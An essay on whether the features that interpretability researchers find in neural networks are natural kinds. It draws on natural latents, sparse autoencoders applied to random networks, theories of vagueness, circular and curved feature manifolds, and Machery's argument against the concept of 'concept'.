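A coarser variable is whether most of the flips in the first batch were heads. The second batch nearly always has the same majority unless the coin is close to fair. If all biases were equally likely at the start, knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about this variable, compared with 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin. The variable is almost redundant, but it does not mediate, because batches with 55% and 95% heads both have a majority of heads yet support very different predictions about the next batch.

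Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem connects the two conditions. If $\Lambda$ mediates between the parts and some variable $\Lambda'$ is redundant across them, then $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$. The reasoning is short:

1. Hold $\Lambda$ fixed. The two parts are now independent, so anything calculated from $X_1$ is independent of anything calculated from $X_2$.
2. By redundancy, $\Lambda'$ calculated from $X_1$ always equals $\Lambda'$ calculated from $X_2$.
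3. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither of them varies.
4. So for each value of $\Lambda$ there is only one value of $\Lambda'$.

If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the conclusion. For the coin, the general bound guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each has a variable that mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, Bob's variable determines it, however Bob thinks about the system. He may describe the coin by its odds and also keep track of its weight, but Alice can still calculate the bias from what he knows. Only natural latents guarantee this. Bob could use the complete record of either batch as his variable, since each mediates trivially, so Alice's variable must be recoverable from either batch, which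 is the redundancy condition.

Kinds such as tigers come close to meeting the two conditions, though Wentworth and Lorell do not draw this inference. A zoologist can identify a tiger from its skin or from its skull. Once she knows the species, the skin reveals much less about the skull than before. It still reveals something, because a large skin probably came from an adult, and adults have large skulls. "Tiger" therefore only partly mediates between skin and skull, which seems to fit Boyd's view of kinds. A complete account would have to include age.

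The theorem would be a good reason to expect convergence if trained networks met its assumptions, but several may fail:

- Alice and Bob must make the same predictions. Real networks differ in accuracy, and a vision model and a language model do not even predict the same things.
- They must agree on how to divide the system into parts. Patches of a photograph don't correspond to words in a caption in any obvious way.
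- Bob's variable must account for all the dependence between the parts. A network that ignores a weak pattern doesn't satisfy this.
- The system must have a natural latent. Many have none of any interest, even approximately.
- Both agents must have a probabilistic model of their observations. A classifier may learn only what it needs to choose a label.

The theorem can also determine what information two networks share without determining which directions represent it. It counts a bias and the corresponding odds as the same natural latent because either can be calculated from the other. The same is true of "right" and "up" and the two diagonals that replace them after a rotation. The theorem also doesn't limit how complicated the calculation may be, and Sutter and colleagues showed that a sufficiently flexible translation proves little.

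Klindt and colleagues discuss a theory that applies more directly to trained networks and covers individual features. They assume that a set of underlying variables, such as whether an elephant is present, generates the data. A classifier trained to the best possible result represents these variables up to a linear change of axes, provided that every variable matters for the task and the combined map from the variables to the classifier's activations is invertible. If only a few variables are active at a time, sparse coding can recover them individually under certain conditions. Two networks that met these requirements would have the same features, apart from their order. But the theory assumes that such variables exist, much as the theorem in Song and colleagues' paper assumes a correct dictionary. Klindt and colleagues compare this assumption to positing an ideal Platonic reality.

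### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

If trained networks agree because they learned something real, networks that have learned nothing should look different. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders on several versions of each model. They then had a language model describe 100 latents from each autoencoder and checked how well the descriptions identified the tokens that activated those latents.

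The versions differed in their weights and in their embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens at the model's input:

| Version | Weights | Embeddings | Quality of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained | high |
| Random layers | random | trained | often close to the trained model |
| Fully random | random | random, but fixed for each token | often close to the trained model |
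| Noise control | trained | new random numbers at every occurrence | near chance |

The autoencoders also often reconstructed the activations of the trained and random models with similar accuracy. The resemblance was weaker in the smallest models. But Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that description scores differed between a trained one-layer model and a random one.

It is not hard to see how a random network can give such results. Its embedding for "cat" means nothing, but it is the same every time "cat" appears, so a latent can respond to that token and a description can predict it. The noise control removes this regularity. Random layers can also preserve sparse structure that is already in their input. If $\mathbf{x}=D\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is a sparse list of features and $D$ contains their arrows, multiplying by random weights $W$ gives

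$$W\mathbf{x}=(WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

The features are the same, and only their directions have changed. Heap and colleagues' toy experiments suggest that random networks with nonlinearities may even make their inputs look sparser, but the experiments don't show which explanation matters more in the language models.

The latents for "cat" could recur even across random networks, since all of them receive the same tokens. So a latent can be projectible and recur without reflecting anything a network has learned.

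Another measure did show a difference. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens. If a share $p_t$ of the activation falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

A latent that responds only to "cat" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as it should if the latents there respond to more abstract things, and stayed lower in the random models. High entropy does not by itself show that latents respond to abstract things, because the noise control had the highest entropy. Gerasimov and colleagues' control with a random GPT-2 showed that agreement between seeds also distinguishes trained models from random ones.

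### Four sources of a joint

A division that a researcher finds in a network can come from the world, the training data, the network's computation or the method of extraction. These form a chain. The world shapes the data, the data shape the network, and the researcher sees the network only through a method. A division can enter at any point and look the same at the end. Comparisons that change one link and keep the others fixed can help to locate it:

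| Possible source | What to change | What to keep the same | Evidence for this source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction method | The method, or its settings | The network and its inputs | The division disappears |
| Network's computation | Trained weights for random ones | The inputs and the method | The division disappears |
| Training data | The data that the network learns from | The design, the training procedure, the test inputs and the method | The division changes with the data |
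| World | The medium, such as photographs for sound recordings | The things that the data are about | The division remains |

Heap and colleagues' experiments cover the first two rows best. The latents for single tokens still appear when the network has random weights, so they don't depend on learning. They disappear in the noise control, so they come from the text the researchers fed to the model rather than from the method alone. The more abstract latents in later layers are better candidates for something the trained network computes.

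Gurnee and colleagues varied only the random seed between models. The universal neurons they found could therefore come from the shared training data or design, but not from one particular set of starting weights. A researcher could test the role of the data by training one model on English and another on Japanese, then looking for the same neurons in both. A neuron that responds to questions might recur, but one that responds to the letters "pr" probably wouldn't.

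Mismatches between networks are also hard to interpret. Shi and colleagues prove that two copies of a simple linear autoencoder can learn permanently different distances from the same data. The difference depends on their starting weights. More data don't remove it, but a penalty on large weights does. Two networks can thus differ because of how they were trained, even when the data contain a division that both could have learned.

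Comparing pictures with captions is the closest existing test of whether the world is the source of recurring features, and the broad categories pass it. But people took the photographs and wrote the captions, so human interests influenced both. A category based on those interests, such as altars, could therefore recur as easily as a natural kind such as gold. A cleaner test could use birds, with one network learning from automatic cameras in a forest and another from automatic sound recorders, both without species labels. If both networks separated the two warblers that shared a name in the Arfak Mountains, human eyesight and human interests would be poor explanations for the agreement.

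## Vague boundaries and continuous features

Even if both networks in that forest separated the two warblers, they might disagree about a hybrid. On the strictest view of natural kinds, such cases shouldn't arise, because a gap separates the members of a kind from everything else. The elements meet this requirement, since an atom can have 79 protons or 80 but nothing in between. Activations don't seem to meet it, because they can take any value from barely above zero to very high.

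### A sorites argument for a feature

Removing one grain from a heap of wheat never stops it from being a heap, so someone who removes the grains one at a time should still have a heap when a single grain is left. This is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap and usually credited by historians to Eubulides, a fourth-century BC philosopher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives three conditions for such an argument. The cases must form a series along the scale that determines whether the word applies, neighbouring cases must differ only slightly, and the word must apply to the first case but not to the last.

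A feature can meet all three. Suppose researchers have named a latent "dog", and they prepare 101 pictures in which a photograph of a dog gradually turns into one of a cushion. The latent's activation falls from 10 on the first picture to 0 on the last, in steps of 0.1. The argument then goes like this:

1. At an activation of 10, the dog feature is present.
2. If the feature is present at one activation, it is also present at an activation 0.1 lower, because such a small difference can't matter.
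3. So it is present at 9.9, at 9.8, and so on down the series.
4. After a hundred steps, it is present at 0.

The conclusion is absurd, since a latent at zero contributes nothing. The usual rule that a latent is active whenever its value is above zero could block the argument, because the latent then stops being active at the step from 0.1 to 0. But the rule only defines "active", and researchers who say that a dog feature is present usually mean more than that the latent is active. At 0.1, the picture probably looks like a cushion, and the latent contributes a hundredth of what it contributes at 10.

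### Is the feature present at 2?

Epistemicists reject the second step of the argument. They hold that one particular decrease takes the feature from present to absent, though nobody can find out which. Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of this view, argues that people's use of a word fixes its boundary in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. The feature is therefore either definitely present or definitely absent at 2. Suppose the boundary is at 1.95. A researcher who calls the feature present at 2 is right, but only by luck, because she can't judge finely enough to have answered differently at 1.9. Williamson concludes that she doesn't know the feature is present.

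Even supporters of epistemicism accept that it is hard to believe, and it is harder to believe about a phrase like "the dog feature is present". Millions of people have used "heap" for centuries, while a small research community has talked about features this way for a few years, so there is much less usage to fix an exact boundary.

Supervaluationists think that a vague word's meaning is incomplete. Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) illustrates this with an invented word, "nice", for numbers. Numbers above 15 are nice and numbers below 13 are not, but the definition doesn't cover 13, 14 and 15. Fine argues that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. If any threshold from 1 to 4 is an acceptable way to make "present" precise, then the feature is present at 5 and absent at 0.5,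 but at 2 the claim that it is present is neither true nor false.

Some claims about borderline cases are still true on this account. If the feature is present at 2, it is also present at 3, wherever the threshold lies. Fine gives the example of a blob on the border between pink and red. It could count as either, but no way of making the words precise makes it both, so "the blob is pink and red" is false. If the blob is also borderline small, "the blob is pink and small" is neither true nor false.

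The main objection is that supervaluationism still implies that there is a lowest activation at which the feature is present. This claim is true under every acceptable threshold, so supervaluationism counts it as true, even though no particular activation can be named as the lowest. The range of acceptable thresholds, from 1 to 4, also has exact ends, yet a threshold of 4.1 seems hardly less acceptable than 4. Philosophers call this problem higher-order vagueness. Fine himself later rejected supervaluationism. In 2020 he argued that vagueness belongs to a whole range of cases and never to a single case, so it would be a mistake to ask about 2 by itself.

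Other philosophers say that truth comes in degrees. This seems to suit a network, whose activations are already numbers, but it requires a rule for converting activations into degrees of truth. If we divide by the maximum of 10, "the feature is present" is 0.2 true at an activation of 2. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* gets a graded curve for the word "tall" in another way. It treats the threshold as variable, with a bell-shaped distribution around 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm, and calculates the probability that a given height exceeds it. For an activation of 2, the same calculation gives 0.16 if the threshold for "present" centres on 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and 0.84 if it centres on 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

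Degrees of truth also give implausible results when combined. A common rule gives "A and B" the lower of the two degrees. If "present" is 0.2 true at 2 and "absent" is 0.8 true, then "present and absent" is 0.2 true, but it should be plainly false. Fine used the pink and red blob to make this objection to theories that calculate the truth of a compound sentence from the truth of its parts.

### Vague edges and real kinds

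None of these answers makes the dog feature unreal. Mount Everest exists even though nobody can say to the metre where it ends. Every ancestor of today's tigers belonged to the same species as its parents, yet the earliest were not tigers. If natural selection works on gradual variation, biological kinds must have blurred boundaries in time. This is one reason Boyd did not require an exact list of properties for membership and Dupré rejects the demand for gaps between kinds.

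The philosopher Mark Sainsbury compared belonging to a vague category to being drawn towards a magnetic pole rather than fitting into a pigeonhole. On this picture, a category needs a pole but not an edge. Mountains have summits, and tigers have a cluster of properties that a common cause maintains. "Tall" has no such pole. The heights of adult men form a single hump around the average, with no second hump for tall men, so only the word separates them from the rest. A latent whose strong activations share many properties could be a kind even if those activations shade off gradually. A sharp cutoff, such as an abrupt stop at an activation of 2, would not make a latent a kind if its activations had nothing in common at any strength.

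Sharp edges can also be purely conventional. Monday ends at midnight exactly, but only because people agreed that it does.

Some boundaries look vague only because nobody has examined them properly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a snake's tail. An anatomist can find where the tail begins by following the ribs down to where they stop, although the question sounds unanswerable. The entry calls a case relatively borderline if a better method could settle it, and absolutely borderline if none could. An activation of 2 could be either kind, depending on what later layers do with it.

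### The word and the computation

On any given input a latent or neuron has an exact value, so nothing in the network is vague in the way that "heap" is. The vagueness lies in the researcher's word. But a network can use a value in ways that make the word easier or harder to sharpen. It may respond to the whole range of values, or it may only respond to whether the value passes some threshold. Two ReLU neurons are enough to build something close to a threshold:

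$$\text{graded: } y=\frac{a}{10},\qquad \text{thresholded: } y=\mathrm{ReLU}(10a-20)-\mathrm{ReLU}(10a-21)$$

| Activation $a$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded $y$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Thresholded $y$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the thresholded network, a researcher has a good reason to call the feature absent at 2 and present at 2.1, whereas in the graded network any threshold would be the researcher's choice. A ReLU network's output always changes continuously, so even the thresholded output has intermediate values, such as 0.5 at 2.05. One could therefore restart the sorites with steps of 0.001 between 2 and 2.1. But nearly all real activations would fall outside that range, so the remaining vagueness would matter little.

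A network may also contain several thresholds for the same unit. One later neuron might respond whenever the dog latent exceeds 2, while another responds only above 5. "Present" would then have two good definitions, one for each use. This fits Dupré's view that kinds in general can be defined differently for different purposes.

The concept a researcher uses to label a feature may itself be a matter of degree. The July 2024 edition of *Circuits Updates*, a collection of informal notes by Anthropic's interpretability team, describes an experiment by Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson. They asked versions of Claude to rate from 0 to 10 how relevant a concept such as brain science was to a passage of text, then checked how often the matching latent was active. The versions mostly agreed with one another and with human spot checks, but Claude 3 Haiku gave more all-or-nothing ratings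 than the others. So the choice of rater can affect how sharp a feature looks. A rater who uses only 0 and 10 will make a concept look either present or absent, even if the latent's activation rises smoothly with the concept's relevance.

### Weak activations

Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump that is weakly active on MAGA hats and people connected with him, and a neuron for the *Titanic* that is weakly active on inputs such as more general stories of voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. In Boyd's terms, these inputs have some of the properties in the cluster but not all of them. The examples fit superposition less well than they fit Cammarata's account of how neurons grow, because interference between overlapping directions would more often produce weak activations on unrelated inputs. However, two neurons are not much evidence.

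Cammarata finds that including weaker activations mostly adds related things to the list of things a neuron responds to, and less often changes whether the neuron makes sense. To decide which activations are too weak to include, researchers commonly keep either a fixed top percentage of a neuron's activations or those above a fixed fraction of its maximum. Suppose a neuron is active 1,000 times, but only 10 of those activations are above half its maximum. The top 10% would then include 90 weaker activations that the other rule leaves out. If 100 activations were above half the maximum, the two rules would select the same ones. Cammarata is reluctant to apply one standard to all neurons, and thinks researchers should give weight to the range and sparsity that each neuron has learned.

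These choices affect his estimate of how many neurons have one main function, as does whether he counts closely related idioms in two languages as one thing or two. Among the neurons he has examined more closely, about 97% are not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations are counted, but the samples are small.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the choices can matter. Imagine 100 neurons, each with a main theme that reaches the neuron's maximum activation:

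- 50 have no other theme.
- 20 have a related second theme that reaches 15% of the maximum.
- 15 have a related second theme that reaches 40%.
- 10 have an unrelated second theme that reaches 25%.
- 5 have an unrelated second theme that reaches 80%.

A theme counts only if it reaches the threshold. The number of neurons with one job is then:

| Threshold, as a share of the maximum | Every theme counts separately | Related themes count as one |
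|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 85 |
| 20% | 70 | 85 |
| 30% | 80 | 95 |
| 50% | 95 | 95 |

The share of these neurons with one job can therefore be reported as 50% or 95%, depending on the definition. Supervaluationism suggests reporting three numbers instead, to show how many classifications depend on that choice. Under every definition in the table, the 50 neurons without a second theme have one job and the 5 with a strong unrelated theme have two. The other 45 have one job under some definitions and two under others.

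There may also be reasons to prefer some thresholds to others. Tigges and colleagues found that a model predicts text almost as well without its weak activations, which favours a high threshold. That reason comes from the network, but it doesn't help to decide whether MAGA hats and Donald Trump are one thing.

### Features that form a curve

A threshold divides a single scale, which measures how strongly a feature is present. Some features also vary in what they represent, such as the day of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that language models arrange the days in a circle, in calendar order, and found similar circles for the months.

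Engels and colleagues needed a way to distinguish a genuinely two-dimensional feature from two simple features that appear together. They define a feature as reducible if some choice of axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. The latitude and longitude of places might be independent in this sense, and breeds of dog might be features that never occur together. No choice of axes splits a circle in either way. If a point on a circle of radius 1 has a first coordinate of 0.6, the second must be 0.8 or −0.8, so the two are not independent. In practice, features meet the condition for reducibility only to a degree, and Engels and colleagues measured how nearly each candidate met it.

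They then tested whether models use the circles. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is" and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. The researchers changed the day's position on the circle and replaced everything else in that layer's activation for the day with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about a different day. They also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and the angle largely determined the model's answer.

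*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper studies how the model breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than letters, so it has to track how many characters the current line contains. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among them. Researchers call such a curve or surface a feature manifold.

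Moving along the curve changes the count that the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues could change whether the model started a new line by replacing the average for a line of 42 characters with the average for another length. Removing the six dimensions had a large effect only where the next token should have been a line break. The curve therefore seems to be part of the computation. The model's estimate is imprecise, however, and probes trained to read the count from the activations were typically off by about five characters.

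### How a dictionary divides a curve

A sparse dictionary has to cover a curve with separate latents, each active over part of it. Gurnee and colleagues found ten latents for the character count in a dictionary of 10 million. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so a line of 50 characters activates both. For most counts, two latents are active, and their relative strengths indicate where the count falls between them. Latents for higher counts have wider ranges.

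The simpler account is that the model represents one quantity, which the dictionary divides into ten overlapping ranges. If every latent were a kind, the model would represent ten kinds of position, and a line of 50 characters would belong to two of them. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra pieces a "complexity tax" on the explanation.

The divisions could have fallen elsewhere. Suppose that activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and that a dictionary has six latents, pointing at 0°, 60°, 120° and so on. A point at an angle $\theta$ between the first two latents needs these amounts of them:

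$$f_{0}=\frac{\sin(60^\circ-\theta)}{\sin 60^\circ},\qquad f_{60}=\frac{\sin\theta}{\sin 60^\circ}$$

A second dictionary has the same six latents, turned by 30°:

| Point | First dictionary | Second dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 of the latent at 0° | 0.58 of the latent at 330°, 0.58 of the latent at 30° |
| 20° | 0.74 at 0°, 0.39 at 60° | 0.20 at 330°, 0.88 at 30° |
| 30° | 0.58 at 0°, 0.58 at 60° | 1.00 at 30° |

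Both dictionaries reconstruct every point exactly with one or two active latents, and their average sparsity penalty is the same. They describe the same circle, and neither way of dividing it is more correct. Some of the latents that fail to recur between training runs may likewise come from different divisions of the same curve.

Wavelengths of visible light vary continuously, and languages divide them into colours differently. Russian has separate basic words for light blue and dark blue, while English uses "blue" for both. Neither language is mistaken about light. The philosopher Diana Raffman found that even within one language, some fluent speakers are willing to draw a sharp line between yellow and orange, though most are not. But colour words are not completely arbitrary. Brent Berlin and Paul Kay reported in 1969 that the best examples of basic colours are much the same across many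 languages.

The latents for the character count may likewise be less arbitrary than those on the evenly filled circle. Gurnee and colleagues say that these latents divide the curve in a "canonical" way, and they found similar latents in dictionaries of different sizes, although some split according to line width. This similarity is expected if a curve has landmarks. The character count starts at 1, so the latents can't be shifted freely along the curve as they can around a circle. The model's precision also seems to fall at higher counts, which may determine how wide a range each latent should cover. These facts can lead different dictionaries to divide the curve in similar places even if later layers don't use 55 characters as a boundary.

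Clusters are an even better guide to where to divide the activations. If all the activations on the circle lay at six evenly spaced points, a dictionary with a latent at each point could represent every input with a single latent, and the sparsity penalty would favour it. Its divisions would then follow gaps in the activations themselves.

A latent for one piece of a curve is also harder to name than a latent for dogs. Passages that activate a latent for lines of 45 to 65 characters may share no subject or wording, so someone who reads them for their meaning will see no pattern. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up that looks for the same curve in openly available models, compares position latents with their automated descriptions to expose such failures.

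### What lies between Monday and Tuesday?

Seven points in calendar order around a centre will suggest a circle even if the network doesn't use the positions between them. In the July 2024 notes, Chris Olah proposed testing whether a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, which would be some evidence for a continuous feature. Without continuity, the circle might be better described as a collection of separate features.

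Engels and colleagues found that the representations of the days of the week formed seven separate clusters around a circle. But when they gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", the representation of the early phrase shifted towards Sunday and that of the late phrase towards Tuesday. They took this as evidence that the circle can represent time continuously.

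In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) examined the claim in more detail and came to the opposite conclusion. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences that combined 22 clock times with the seven days of the week. Time of day moved the representation around the circle by at most 6.3°, whereas neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did. Almost all (99.8%) of the variation between clock times lay outside the plane of the circle.

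They also changed the position on the circle directly, in sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the day halfway towards its neighbour changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large change along the direction that separates late times from early ones, with its component along the circle removed, moved the prediction about 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore represents time of day somewhere other than in the position on the circle.

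The space between two days could instead represent uncertainty about which day it is. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became more equally likely, most activations stayed close to the line from the centre to one of the days and moved inwards, rather than moving around the circle towards the other day. Activations for evenly balanced sentences were 21 to 27% closer to the centre than those for definite ones. The distance along a line seems to be a matter of degree, like the activation of the dog latent, while the choice of line is close to all or nothing.

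Despite these results, the circular order is still meaningful, since the angle identifies the day. But Gupta and colleagues cite two reasons for caution about what a circle shows. Lucas Prieto and colleagues found that correlations in the training data can produce such an arrangement. Sheridan Feucht and colleagues report that a model that arranges cyclic concepts in a circle doesn't always use the circle to calculate with them, and that Llama does this arithmetic by ordinary base-10 addition.

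### Tests for a sharp boundary

The weekday study also contains some of the most direct measurements of how sharp a network's divisions are. To look for a threshold in what later layers do, Gupta and colleagues drew a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days. They moved the activation around this curve in equal steps at layer 2 and recorded how the model's output changed. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days, much like that of the thresholded network in the table. The contrast grew stronger from layer to layer, so the later computation was sharpening the division.

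The researchers got the same result when they calculated how strongly a small change in the early activation, in any direction, affects layer 28. This sensitivity was lowest along seven spokes, one for each day. The same pattern held for weekdays in Mistral 7B and, less uniformly, in GPT-2 XL. Earlier studies had found that activations from real inputs tend to lie in stable regions, where small changes have little effect, with sensitive boundaries between them.

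How smoothly the output changes depends on where in the network a researcher intervenes. Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) moved activations around the weekday circle near the end of the network, and the output changed smoothly. Gupta and colleagues also got a smoother change there. They explain that few layers remain after that point, so the change passes almost directly into the next-word probabilities. A smooth response near the output is therefore weak evidence that earlier layers treat the feature as continuous.

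The steps might also come from the vocabulary, since the model has a separate token for each day and none for anything in between. When the researchers removed all weekday-related tokens from the output, the steps became smaller but did not disappear. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear what causes stable regions, or whether low sensitivity reliably marks activations that occur on real inputs. Weekdays also favour sharp boundaries because there are only seven of them. The same tests would be more informative for a quantity that varies continuously in the world, such as colour.

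Another sign of a sharp boundary is two separate peaks in the activations, with few values between them. Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday and plotted the activations. The days overlapped heavily. The typical scatter around each day was 0.65 of the circle's radius, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart. If the scatter is bell-shaped and the same in every direction, its standard deviation along the line between two days is

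$$\frac{0.65}{\sqrt2}\approx0.46$$

Two equal bell curves merge into a single hump unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. These are about 1.96 apart, so a plot along that line would show no gap.

The overlap came mostly from the surrounding text, which shifted all the days together. The researchers replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23, and seven distinct clusters appeared. On the same assumptions, neighbouring days are then about 5.5 standard deviations apart. Raw activations can therefore form a single hump even when there is a real division.

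Two peaks can also mislead. If a collection contains photographs of dogs and of cushions but nothing in between, even a graded latent will have one peak at high values and another near zero, because the collection itself has a gap. A researcher needs intermediate inputs, like the 101 pictures in the sorites or the sentences about uncertain flights, to find out whether the network creates a gap where the inputs have none.

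Training might also provide evidence of a boundary, if a unit begins to treat a whole group of inputs alike at one moment rather than one by one. But a model's score can jump even when the underlying change is gradual. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and its probability for the correct one rises steadily from 10% to 90%. Its accuracy, which depends only on which answer is more probable, will jump from 0 to 100% as the probability passes 50%. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found a similar case in a small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. Its accuracy on new problems rose abruptly long after it had memorised the training examples, but measurements of its internal workings showed that the mechanism responsible had been growing gradually beforehand. To use training as a test, researchers would have to track the unit's own activations and effects as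 well as the model's score.

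## Whether features themselves form a natural kind

Each feature could be a natural kind even if features as a class are not. Gold is a natural kind, and tigers may be another, but no science studies the class that contains only gold and tigers. Features might likewise have so little in common that nobody could say much about them in general. If "feature" does name a kind, as "cell" does, then studying curve detectors should help researchers predict how latents for Korean text behave.

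### Four things called features

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) lists four things that interpretability researchers call features. In early work, the word referred to individual neurons. Other researchers use it for directions in activation space along which some property varies. Today it most commonly refers to entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, while people who trace circuits often mean the circuit's components. According to Joshi and colleagues, all four are internal parts of a model on which a researcher can intervene.

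The four overlap, since neurons and latents both correspond to directions and a circuit can consist of either. But they differ in what determines which features a layer has:

| Sense of "feature" | What determines which features there are | Number in a layer of 512 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | The network's design | 512 |
| Direction | Nothing beyond the space itself | Unlimited |
| Dictionary entry | The training of the autoencoder | One for each entry, in a dictionary whose size the researcher chooses |
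| Circuit component | The behaviour under study and the cut-off for influence | Varies with both |

Many findings about features hold in only one sense of the term. For example, everyone who examines a network finds the same neurons, but two autoencoders that Paulo and Belrose trained on the same data shared only 42% of their latents.

The best candidate for a general law is that features become broader when fewer units are available. Cammarata saw this in the neurons of small image classifiers, and Bricken and colleagues in the latents of small dictionaries. But the law seems to be about limited capacity rather than features, because the same would be true of almost anything that a learning procedure has to cover with a limited number of units. A shop that sorts its customers into five groups, for example, will get broader groups than one that sorts them into fifty.

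Joshi and colleagues define a feature as any subspace of a layer's representation, such as a line or plane through the origin, and leave experiments to determine whether a given subspace means anything. This definition makes claims easier to state exactly, but it also counts a random direction as a feature. The only things true of all features are therefore theorems of geometry, and the class is no more a natural kind than Mill's class of white objects.

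They also warn that a direction can be a feature in one sense but not in another. A linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a network's activations, can often identify a property from them accurately. But Yanai Elazar and colleagues found in 2021 that a probe's accuracy doesn't show how much BERT relies on the property. Removing information about where phrases begin and end hardly affected the model's word predictions, but removing information about parts of speech made them much worse. A property can therefore be readable along a direction that the network hardly uses.

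### Machery's argument about concepts

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about the word "concept". Machery (2009), in *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, a summary of his book, argues that they would probably do better to stop using it. As he defines the term, a person's concept of dogs is the information about dogs that the person retrieves from long-term memory by default when classifying dogs, reasoning about them or understanding the word. His argument goes roughly like this:

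1. A natural kind is a class whose members share many scientifically important properties because of one or more causal mechanisms. (He takes this from Boyd.)
2. At least three sorts of information fit the definition of a concept. A prototype records what dogs are typically like, exemplars record particular dogs such as Fido and Rover, and a theory records causal knowledge about dogs.
3. People typically have all three for the same category, and often use them in different mental processes.
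4. The three have little in common except what the definition already requires, such as being in long-term memory.
5. So concepts are not a natural kind.
6. A science should drop a term that fails to pick out a natural kind, unless the benefits of keeping it clearly outweigh the costs.

The evidence for step 3 is that different theories best explain different experiments. In many tasks, people generalise according to similarity and typicality, which suggests they use prototypes or exemplars. But when Julia Proffitt and colleagues asked landscapers, taxonomists and park workers to generalise from some trees to others, the experts often reasoned about causal mechanisms instead.

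Machery accepts that people know things about dogs, but he worries that the word "concept" encourages psychologists to look for properties that all concepts share, which would be a waste of effort if there are hardly any.

*A Response to Machery's Response*, a blog post by one of Machery's critics, argues that there isn't enough evidence that prototypes and exemplars work in separate processes. In *Are concepts a natural kind?* (2023), Guido Löhr argues that Machery's conclusion depends on defining concepts as stable and independent of context.

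Weiskopf (2010), in *The theoretical indispensability of concepts*, accepts that concepts are varied but thinks they are a functional kind, defined by what they do, whatever they consist of. Hearts are also a functional kind, since a fish's heart and a human heart differ in structure but both pump blood. In his view, concepts explain how people can combine ideas freely and think about things they aren't perceiving. The visual system may also store prototypes, but these don't combine freely with other ideas, and a psychologist who talked only about prototypes couldn't say how these differ from concepts. Weiskopf proposes that a functional category is provisionally a kind if models that include it explain and unify more than models that leave it out.

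### The same argument about features

Neither philosopher discusses neural networks here, but Machery's argument applies to them quite well. Researchers use "feature" for several sorts of thing. Joshi and colleagues identify a common theme, that a researcher can intervene on all of them, but this is close to being part of the word's meaning.

The comparison fails at step 3 because prototypes and exemplars are supposed to be separate bodies of information, whereas a neuron and a latent may be two descriptions of the same activity. Researchers have also found similarities that don't follow from any definition. Arora and colleagues found that neurons give as sparse a description as latents do, and Shone and Dunlap found that neurons' output vectors steer models about as well as vectors from extra training.

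Weiskopf's reply also has a counterpart, which is that a feature could be any variable that a network's computation uses, whatever it consists of. Many researchers give roughly this definition when asked. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, for example, use "feature" for the relevant variables in a model's computation. They say that these are generally not neurons, which is hard to reconcile with Cammarata's results.

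The trouble is that a network's variables are hard to identify, even in a tiny network. Researchers have given three successive accounts of one layer in a small network that does modular addition. They first checked every possible input and concluded that the layer multiplies sines and cosines, without explaining how. They then suggested that it relies on the identity

$$xy=\frac{(x+y)^2}{4}-\frac{(x-y)^2}{4}$$

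and approximates the two squares with straight segments, which ReLUs can produce. A later analysis found that the layer approximates a trigonometric integral instead. The last two accounts give nearly the same outputs but use different intermediate quantities, so they disagree about the layer's variables. The clearest cases in which researchers have identified such variables all seem to come from small networks that learned mathematical tasks.

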